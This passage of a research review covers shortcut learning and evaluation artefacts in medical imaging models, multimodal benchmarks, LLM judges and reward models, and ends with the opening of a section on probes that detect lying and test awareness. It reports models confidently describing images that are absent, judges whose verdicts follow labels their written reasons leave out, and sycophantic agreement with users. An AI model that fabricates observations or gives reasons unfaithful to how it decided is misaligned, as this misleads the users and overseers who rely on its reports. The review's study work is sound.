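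This shows only that the scanner's identity can be decoded. To test whether a diagnostic network would use it, Bender and colleagues varied the correlation between scanner and disease in the training data. In one version, the correlation was 0.5. If both scanners and both diagnoses are equally common, three-quarters of one scanner's patients are then ill, compared with a quarter of the other's. A network trained on these data did well while the correlation held, but did steadily worse as it weakened or reversed. A network trained without the correlation performed about equally well throughout. When the correlation in training was perfect, the network's diagnosis depended entirely on the scanner.

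As the link grew stronger, the explanation maps shifted from the tissue to the area above the skin and to an arc of electronic noise. That shift would have been a good warning to a developer. But another network could use the same proxy while its map highlighted the tissue, because a tiny patch of tissue is enough to identify the scanner. Masking wouldn't help much in that case, since no single region contains the proxy.

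### Medical questions without the picture

Early diagnostic networks received only an image. A current multimodal model also receives a question and often a list of possible answers, each of which can give the answer away. In September 2025, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on illustrated cases from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. These are the results for four of the models:

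| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

A model can legitimately answer some questions without the image, because the questions usually describe the patient, and a doctor could often make a reasonable guess from the age and symptoms. Gu and colleagues therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, many with no more detail than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image and 66.3% with it.

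The researchers then replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. After they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the image but rose to 90.9% with it. The model's advantage over guessing must have depended on the original set of options. It may have seen these public questions during training and remembered which answer went with which set, or it may have learned more general patterns in how people write wrong options, but this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

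GPT-4o got only 3.4% of the 175 questions right without the image, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, so a low score on a blind test can be a sign of good behaviour.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this the mirage effect. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or said that no image was there. A doctor whose upload failed could therefore receive a confident report of a melanoma.

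Asadi and colleagues also compared four models' accuracy with and without images on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, with figures for individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%. These percentages overstate the effect because they aren't corrected for guessing. For example, one benchmark consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, so a model that got 75% right with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Counting only accuracy above the 20% expected from guessing, the ratio is 57%, which is still large for a test of vision.

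The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On hidden test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This is strong evidence of a flaw in the benchmark. It is a poor basis for judging radiologists, who, unlike the model, hadn't practised on more than half a million questions in the same format.

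The wording of a blind test also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 was usually less accurate when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses subtler patterns when it behaves as if it can see the image. The instruction to guess might also make the model more cautious. In either case, evaluators who ask a model to guess could underestimate how much of a benchmark it can answer without images.

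A model may give the same answer with and without an image because it ignored the image, or because the image confirmed what the text suggested. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to mark answers as suspected mirages, then tests whether a probe can predict the mark from the model's activations. The mark is a proxy, because the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it.

### Repairing and filtering the questions

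One response to a high blind score is to remove the questions that models can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues tested three models and removed every question that at least one of them got right without the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. On those, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing.

The filter partly explains the low score. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions, and the filter would remove all of those. The filter also tends to keep questions where the text points to a wrong answer, so a model that relies even partly on the text will do especially badly. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

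Editing the questions gives better evidence about what models were using. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six medical benchmarks. A set of open models averaged 62.6% on them with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. One suspected cue was a right answer that was longer or more specific than the wrong ones. In 306 questions with this cue, the researchers used a language model to edit wrong options to match the right answer more closely in length and specificity, leaving the image, question and right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that the edit drew them to the edited options rather than just making the questions harder. The edited options may also have become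 more plausible in other ways.

Smaller sets of edits reduced accuracy less. It fell by 3.5 points when the researchers removed giveaway words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options, and by 4.8 points when they removed cases where only the right answer mentioned a location or direction.

Wang and colleagues then built a set of 1,000 questions by combining repairs with filtering. Text-only accuracy on this set was 5.2%, but the repairs alone don't explain that figure. It is far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers selected difficult questions that seemed to need the image. Models scored only 26.6% with the full input and slightly higher, 28.5%, with the image and options but no question text. In a sample of 70 wrong answers, the researchers attributed 29 to problems with the question or data. The new set is harder to answer without the image,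 but a low score on it can result from bad questions as well as from a model's inability to read the image.

### Higher scores with less use of the image

If a model can get a benchmark's answers right in an unintended way, training for accuracy can strengthen that unintended way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, before and after reinforcement learning on medical questions with images. This kind of training rewards the model for right answers, however it reaches them. Both versions were tested with the right image, with a grey rectangle, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

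On PMC-VQA, a set of questions about images from medical papers, training raised accuracy with the correct image from 50% to 57%. Accuracy rose much more with a random image, from 25% to 44%, and with the grey rectangle, from 29% to 48%. The gap between the correct image and a random one therefore shrank from 25 points to 13. The training questions also came from PMC-VQA, so the model may have learned patterns in how that dataset's questions and options are written.

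Each benchmark had only 100 test questions, and the result was less clear elsewhere. Across all four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, while the share of answers that changed when the researchers swapped the image fell from 48% to 40%. On the VQA-RAD benchmark, the two measures of image use moved in opposite directions. The accuracy gap between the right image and a random one grew from 9 points to 17, but the share of changed answers fell from 43% to 29%. This can happen if a model changes fewer of its answers but more of those changes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

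An unchanged answer does not show that a model ignored the image, because a question such as "Is the liver normal?" can have the same right answer for two different scans. A model that reads both scans perfectly would then answer the same way twice. Zafar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that unchanged answers ignore the image, and they treat the share of changed answers as the better sign of whether a model uses it. They also highlight that a version trained only on text did better on PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, with random images (65%) than with the right ones (56%), but with 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

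### Why a low score doesn't clear a dataset

A partial-input test can only find patterns in the part of the input that it keeps. To show how much it could miss, Feng and colleagues altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together gave away the label:

| Label | Code words (premise + hypothesis) |
|---|---|
| Entailment (true) | A+B, C+D, E+F |
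| Contradiction (false) | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral (neither) | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word appears once with every label, so one code word alone doesn't predict the label. A model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code, but a model given both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task has the same structure.

Real datasets can contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 70.1% right. When they added just the last noun of each premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the extra word corrected about 15% of the first model's errors. In one case, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the extra word was "camera". Captions that mention a camera often describe smiling children, so the model correctly chose "contradiction". A person might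 make the same guess about a photograph, but the dataset should test careful comparison of two sentences.

This limits what a developer can conclude from filtering a dataset. If the developer removed every question that a hypothesis-only model gets right, this pattern would remain, and a model trained on the full input could still learn it.

### Why a high score doesn't condemn a model

A model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because one is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with a model trained on full SNLI examples. They chose examples that a simple model, such as one that read only the hypothesis, had labeled correctly. Then they rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis said that a girl was riding in a desert. They changed the premise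 from a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true instead of false.

A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answers and get the edited examples wrong. The full-input model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, which shows that it had learned to use the premise. It did best when the label changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment (42%). It got 91% on ordinary examples, so it probably still relied on the hypothesis to some extent, although the edited examples may have been harder for other reasons.

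Srikanth and Rudinger's edits form a separating test, which is better evidence for a claim about a model than a partial-input score. The multimodal equivalent is to edit or replace the image so that the right answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. Blind tests are still a sensible place to start because they are easy to run and help identify which benchmarks need closer study.

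### Training on the test set

A blind test of an existing model can also make a benchmark look safer than it is. The model might do badly only because it hasn't yet learned the patterns in the benchmark, and a later model trained on similar questions might learn them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers look for these patterns directly by training a model on the test questions, which is normally cheating, before they release the benchmark.

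They divide the test questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test once, so every question is answered by a model that hasn't trained on it. The gain over the same model's score before this training estimates how much of the benchmark a model could learn to answer from its text. The original procedure for partial-input tests is similar but uses a separate training set. Most multimodal benchmarks come with only a test set, which may also have quirks of its own.

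These are the results for Qwen2-7B, a small language model that never saw an image or video:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (depth, counting and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

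VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which makes patterns in the answers more likely. In VSI-Bench, for example, the right answer to more than half the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

Models can pick up these patterns from ordinary training data too. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about different rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the first figure would think the model had become much better at judging space, but most of the gain did not depend on the video.

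MMMU has a different weakness from VSI-Bench. GPT-4o got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images, but the small model learned little from the other test questions. GPT-4o was probably relying mainly on knowledge it already had, such as facts about art or medicine. Rebalancing the answers wouldn't fix that, though it could help with VSI-Bench. A blind test alone wouldn't have revealed this difference, because both weaknesses let a model answer correctly without the visual input.

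Each question also gets its own score, so designers can see which ones to rewrite or remove. In a trial on VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. But the rules removed far more of some question types than others, so the shorter benchmark doesn't measure quite the same mix of skills.

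A small gain from this kind of training is weaker evidence than a large one. The −0.7 for MMMU is based on the probability that the model gave to the right option. Counting right answers instead gives a gain of 5.4 points, and a stronger language model might learn more. The method also has the limitation that Feng and colleagues found. The language model never sees the images, so it would miss any pattern that involves them, even one as simple as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

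## Changing one attribute at a time in judges and reward models

A counterfactual pair keeps the evidence that a blind test would remove and changes one other attribute. Such pairs suit judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers, because an evaluator can keep an answer word for word and change only what the judge reads about it.

### Labels on unchanged answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judges to pick the better of two texts. After the texts, they added a sentence about each one, saying, for example, that a person wrote it recently or that a language model generated it. They then swapped the two sentences and asked again. They used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing.

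A judge that ignores the labels should choose the first text equally often in both versions. If it chose the first text in 65 pairs when that text had the newer date and in 35 when it had the older one, the shift would be 30 points. These are the shifts for the stories, along with how often the judges' written reasons mentioned the label:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950: shift | Date mentioned | Human over language model: shift | Source mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Education mentioned |
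|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The shift is a net figure, so it undercounts the changed verdicts if some moved toward the favoured label and others moved away from it.

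Marioriyad and colleagues describe an order of trust for sources, with human authors first, then language models, then unknown sources. All six judges favored human authors over language models. The ranking of language models above unknown sources has less support, because the paper reports that comparison for only two judges, with shifts of 2 to 4 points on 100 pairs. An "expert" label had more effect than a "human" one. On ELI5, it moved GPT-4o by 18 points relative to an unknown source, compared with 7 for a "human" label.

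Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction, so the judges weren't simply reacting to any extra sentence. The average shift across all labels was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points), even though a judge might have some reason to distrust a factual answer from 1950 that it can't check, and that reason hardly applies to a story.

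### Reasons that leave out the label

Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points when the date changed. Its explanations never mentioned the date, so someone checking this judge by reading them would not have found the problem.

Mentioning a label isn't a reliable sign of reliance either. On ELI5, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons, but the model's choices shifted by only 3 points. The date appeared in 57% of its reasons, and its choices shifted by 32 points. The requested format also put the verdict first and a brief reason second, so a missing label is less surprising than it would be in a long argument leading up to a verdict.

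Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels change a judge's reasons even when its verdict stays the same. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document. In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. The labels gave the summaries' true sources, swapped them, or added a meaningless official-looking badge. The wording of the reasons changed a great deal, but almost any change to a prompt can do that. A more specific measure was whether the reasons resembled a description of the type of summary that the label favoured. Mistral-7B scored highest, at about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fewer than half its reasons leaned toward the label. This is weak evidence that the labels shaped the reasons.

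The evidence about verdicts is stronger. The judges first gave verdicts on summaries with swapped labels. When they then learned the true labels, they revised 76–85% of those verdicts, although the summaries hadn't changed. Some of these revisions may reflect compliance, since a correction can look like a request to reconsider.

Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes with quotations for each criterion and score the summaries from those notes alone, which they could not change. Revisions fell to between 5% and 22%. The judges also called 82–94% of near-identical pairs a tie, which they had almost never done before. These ties could explain some of the drop, because a judge without a preference has less to revise. But when the judges assessed each criterion without fixed notes, they called nearly as many ties (71–84%) and revisions stayed at 76–82%, so fixing the evidence first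 probably helped. The results have no error margins, and larger models may behave differently.

### Separating a cue from noise

A judge may change its verdict when it reads exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

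Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, changed about 9% of its verdicts when it judged the same everyday user questions again. If a cue changed 15% of them, the excess would be about 6 percentage points.

The tests covered two older judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), five judges from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The best-known bias of language-model judges, favouring an answer because of its position, has almost disappeared from the newest ones. Swapping the two answers produced an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and at most 6 for the 2026 judges. Sensitivity to emotional tone and fake citations had not weakened. The newer judges also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

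All eight typed decision models had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B, so Lukassen and colleagues could compare them with the original. The excess for a claim that most people preferred the worse answer was 6 points for Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 points for the two decision models built on it. The difference could come from the extra training, the format of the request, or the lack of a written explanation.

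Two of their controls would be useful in any test of this kind. One is a neutral note, such as one saying that an answer came from a software engineer. For the typical decision model, that note had an excess of 4 points, while a note saying that the answer came from someone like a refugee or a woman had an excess of 3. Without the neutral note, the 3 points might have looked like a small demographic bias.

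The other control is to put the cue on both the better and the worse answer. When Lukassen and colleagues attached a fake citation to the worse answer, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. Attaching the same kind of citation to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. These models penalize the citations wherever they appear, which would look like better judgment on a benchmark that put them only on worse answers.

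A cue can also move a model's probability without changing its verdict. With citations, position, claimed majorities and tone, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. That may not matter to someone who only needs the verdict, but it matters if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training.

### A shifted threshold or worse discrimination

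An explanation is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a label, because a good explanation can contain real evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations. Fourteen judges saw the image but no answer key, and accepted or rejected each answer.

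The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when the answers came without an explanation, 29.7% when they came with a plain justification, and 28.6% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective than a plain justification, with a rejection rate of 29.9%.

The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so it isn't obvious from these figures whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes/no decisions, separates the two. Let W be the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected. The function z converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then

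discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(R)

criterion: c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

A higher d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong better. A lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. The judges' average rates give the following values:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (W) | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected (R) | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
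| Criterion (c) | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge, averaged them, and got much the same result. The criterion fell by 0.39 with a plain justification, while discrimination didn't clearly change. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed that the judges were missing more errors.

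Generic text with no information about the question made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. So the judges responded to whether an explanation supported the answer, but did not check it well enough against the image. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered 93% correctly by themselves, persuasive arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

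Not every model showed this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. The eight open models lost about 20 points on average.

If the threshold is the main problem, telling judges to be stricter is a natural remedy. That instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so developers would need to test it on their own judge. Even a stable shift in the threshold can distort a comparison, because a model that explains its answers will look better than an equally accurate one that doesn't.

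### Rewriting an answer twice

An explanation is separate from the answer it supports, but changing an answer's tone, length or complexity requires rewriting it. The rewrite may change other attributes too.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. But both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. A fearful or angry rewrite could easily have made it less clear. Some rewrites changed the verdicts of almost every language-model judge and others changed almost none, which may mean that some rewrites made the answer worse than others did.

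*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct for such side effects in reward models. A language model rewrites each answer to add or remove the attribute, then rewrites the result to reverse that change. The method compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

To see why this helps, split the reward into two parts. One part depends on the attribute and on content that rewriting never touches. Call it V₁ when the attribute is present and V₀ when it is absent. The other part, e, depends on incidental features that rewriting may alter, such as typos or formatting. For an answer that starts without the attribute:

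original = V₀ + e

rewrite = V₁ + e′

rewrite of the rewrite = V₀ + e″

The true effect of the attribute is V₁ − V₀. The two possible comparisons are

rewrite − original = (V₁ − V₀) + (e′ − e)

rewrite − rewrite of the rewrite = (V₁ − V₀) + (e′ − e″)

The first comparison is wrong by the effect of any changes that rewriting makes to the incidental features. In the second comparison, both texts have been rewritten. If e′ and e″ are equal on average, they cancel over many answers and leave the true effect.

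Suppose that the attribute adds 0.5 to the reward, and that going through the rewriter costs 0.3:

| | Answer starts without the attribute | Answer starts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rewrite | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Effect estimated from one rewrite | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect estimated from two rewrites | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The naive comparison with the original gives 0.2 for answers that start without the attribute and 0.8 for answers that start with it. These errors would cancel in a collection with equal numbers of both, but not if rewriting changes the scores of one kind of answer more than the other.

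Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, an attribute a reward model should ignore. In one example, the reward model FsfairX gave the original review −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole collection, the error from a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

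### When the errors don't cancel

The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the incidental features of a rewrite must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite changes the attribute. Second, the effect of these features on the reward must not depend on the attribute. If the attribute is formality, for instance, a typo must lower the reward by the same amount in a formal answer as in a casual one.

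The first assumption fits typo fixes well, because the rewriter can't fix the same typo twice, but it doesn't fit damage that builds up with each rewrite. If every rewrite lost a little more detail and lowered the score by another 0.3, the rewrite of the rewrite in the left-hand column would score 1.4 instead of 1.7, and the estimated effect would be 0.8. The direction of the change can matter too. If side effects lowered the score by 0.3 when the rewriter added the attribute but by only 0.1 when it removed the attribute, the estimate would be 0.3.

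Double rewrites are likely to have trouble with length, because shortening an answer usually drops information, and a rewriter that lengthens it again has to restore that information or make something up. The method can still expose a large error. The reward model ArmoRM gave a reward of 0.117 to one ELI5 answer, a carelessly typed account of how controls in shooting games developed. A longer rewrite received 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite received 0.147. Most of the increase remained after the shortening, so it probably came from tidier prose rather than length.

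Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewrites than when they compared long answers with short ones. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler comparison. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because FsfairX did much worse on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. But RM-Bench changes detail and formatting along with length, so its elaborate answers could strongly affect a model's scores even if length itself has only a weak effect.

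Editing in both directions is a rougher check that doesn't need a second rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates short descriptions of behaviours that might explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and confirms a description only if the first answer's reward rises and the second's falls. If rewriting simply improved every answer, the second reward would not fall.

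For FsfairX, only 36% of the descriptions that GPT-4o proposed passed both tests. He and colleagues trained smaller models on the outcomes of such tests, which raised the rate to 44–48%. Most descriptions still failed, although they sounded reasonable enough for a capable model to propose. The check covers only the direction of each change, so it can't measure how much a behaviour matters.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

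Image editors now make similar experiments possible in medicine. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) takes a real chest X-ray with no recorded disease and adds a disease the user names, keeping the patient's other anatomy as close as possible to the original. The diagnostic models in the study predict several diseases at once. If such a model bases each prediction on that disease's own signs, adding fluid in the lungs shouldn't raise the predicted probability of a hernia.

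In all four existing models tested, adding one disease to an X-ray changed the predictions for the others. Ark+, a large model trained on many collections of X-rays, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models may have learned that a patient with one visible problem often has several, which is true in hospitals but doesn't help a doctor identify a particular disease.

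The edits sometimes changed more than the intended disease. Two radiologists found 93% of the images realistic, but saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images for most of the other diseases, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. A model that raised its prediction of an enlarged heart was therefore often right. Unwanted heart changes don't as easily explain why the prediction of a hernia rose. Running the editor without adding any disease would be another control, and would separate the effect of the disease from traces left by the editing.

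Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real and edited images together. Its AUROC for hernia was 0.92 on held-out images from the real collection and 0.90 on images from a Spanish hospital, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 for an existing model trained on the same real collection. For lung masses, the new model did better than the existing one on the original collection but slightly worse on the Spanish images. Because each edited image had exactly one added disease, the new model also learned a new shortcut, treating one disease as evidence against the others. Adding several diseases to some of the images might prevent this.

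### Averaging over the edits

The same kind of edit can correct a prediction without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make one version of an input for each possible value of a known cue, run the model on every version, and average the predictions. Asking a judge to compare two answers in both orders is a simple case.

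In one of their tasks, a language model decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Each problem ends with the user saying that the solution is right, that it is wrong, or that they aren't sure. The researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which this opinion was closely linked to the label, then reversed the link for the test. The average AUROC was 0.06, meaning the models almost always ranked incorrect solutions above correct ones. Averaging over the three opinions raised it to 0.70, about the same as training on balanced data (0.69). Models without fine-tuning also did badly, with an AUROC of 0.11, presumably because they tended to agree with the user, and averaging raised theirs to 0.61.

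Their theory explains why this works. If the cue and the evidence are independent once the label is known, an ideal model's prediction satisfies

log-odds with cue s = log-odds from the evidence alone + λ(s)

where λ(s) is the logarithm of how common the cue is among correct solutions divided by how common it is among incorrect ones. Suppose that there are two possible cues. One accompanies 95% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, and the other has the opposite pattern. Then λ is about +2.9 or −2.9. For a solution that the evidence makes 70% likely to be correct, the model predicts 98% with the first cue and 11% with the second. The average is 54%, whichever cue the user supplied.

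Equal weights preserve the ranking, since a solution with better evidence always gets a higher average. But they pull the probabilities toward 50%. The correct weights, 0.68 and 0.32 here, are the shares of similar solutions that had each cue in training. With these weights the average is 70% again.

Without the training data, Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. The estimated weights worked well when fine-tuning had covered the whole text, with an AUROC of 0.75. When fine-tuning had covered only the labels, they scored 0.65, slightly below equal weights at 0.68. The final method decides which weights to trust using three checks that need no labelled data.

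The method requires knowing which cue to change and editing it accurately, and each extra value of the cue requires another run of the model. An opinion at the end of a problem is easy to replace, but changing a confident tone throughout an essay would involve all the difficulties of rewriting.

### Edits that a model would never meet

In all these tests, an edit can produce an input that would never occur in use, and a model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves. For example, ELI5 includes an answer about solid-state drives, which nobody could have written in 1950. Reber and colleagues found that their rewriter, when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative in tone, produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A reward model that gives these phrases a lower score may be reacting to the strange English rather than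 the negative tone.

How much an unrealistic edit matters depends on the claim. Pfungst tested Clever Hans by staying bent over after the horse had reached the right number of taps. No ordinary questioner would do this, but the trials were still good evidence that the horse followed his posture. Likewise, a judge that changes its verdict when given an impossible date is using the date. Estimating how many verdicts go wrong in practice also requires knowing how often such cues occur and which answers they accompany.

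The objection is stronger when the oddness itself could cause the reaction. Controls help if they are equally odd. A neutral note is as unusual as a note about the author's identity, and the double rewrite compares two texts produced by the rewriter. Asking people whether an edited input looks real is less conclusive. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their images may contain changes that a network can use but no radiologist can see.

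Pairs of real X-rays could provide another check. Cooke and colleagues collected 3,261 pairs in which a patient without recorded disease developed one within two years. They used these pairs to judge how well the editor preserved a patient's anatomy, but the pairs could also show whether predictions for other diseases rise without any editing. Patients change in other ways over two years, so this evidence would have different weaknesses from the edited images.

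The theory behind averaging over edits assumes that the edits are realistic. Matton and colleagues assume that every edited text could have appeared in training, and that each cue occurred at least sometimes with each label. If a cue had always matched the label, the training data would provide no evidence of how the model should respond to the opposite combination. The model's response would still matter to anyone who expects the cue to stop matching the label, but there would be no reason to expect the average to recover the right probability.

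What counts as realistic can also change once people learn how a judge behaves. Few answers now include a note saying that an expert wrote them, but anyone whose work a language model will grade can add one.

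## Detectors of lying and of test awareness

Editing an input can show whether a model's answer depends on a cue, but a model may have information that its answer doesn't reveal. To find out whether a model is lying or has recognised a test, researchers often train a probe on its activations. The probe is also a learned classifier, so it can rely on a proxy, as a network that reads X-rays can.

### What the labels leave open

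To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and record the activations, h, at one layer and one position in the text, often the last token. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Logistic regression, a common method, adjusts the weights w and the constant b until σ(score) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for the true statements minus the average for the false ones. Either way, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and examples that lie further along it score higher.

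Only the labels connect this direction with truth. If every true answer in the training data is also the answer the user asked for, the labels for "true" and "as requested" are identical, and training on either produces the same probe. Held-out examples from the same source share the coincidence, so they can't separate the two. Probes for other properties, including whether a model's own answer is correct, have the same problem.

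### True answers and prescribed answers

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that separates the two. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit and specifies a letter for each value, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The letters change on every trial, so no letter consistently stands for either value.

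On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Write them as t and a, each +1 or −1, and suppose that the activations contain a direction for each. A probe can then mix the two:

score = α × t + β × a

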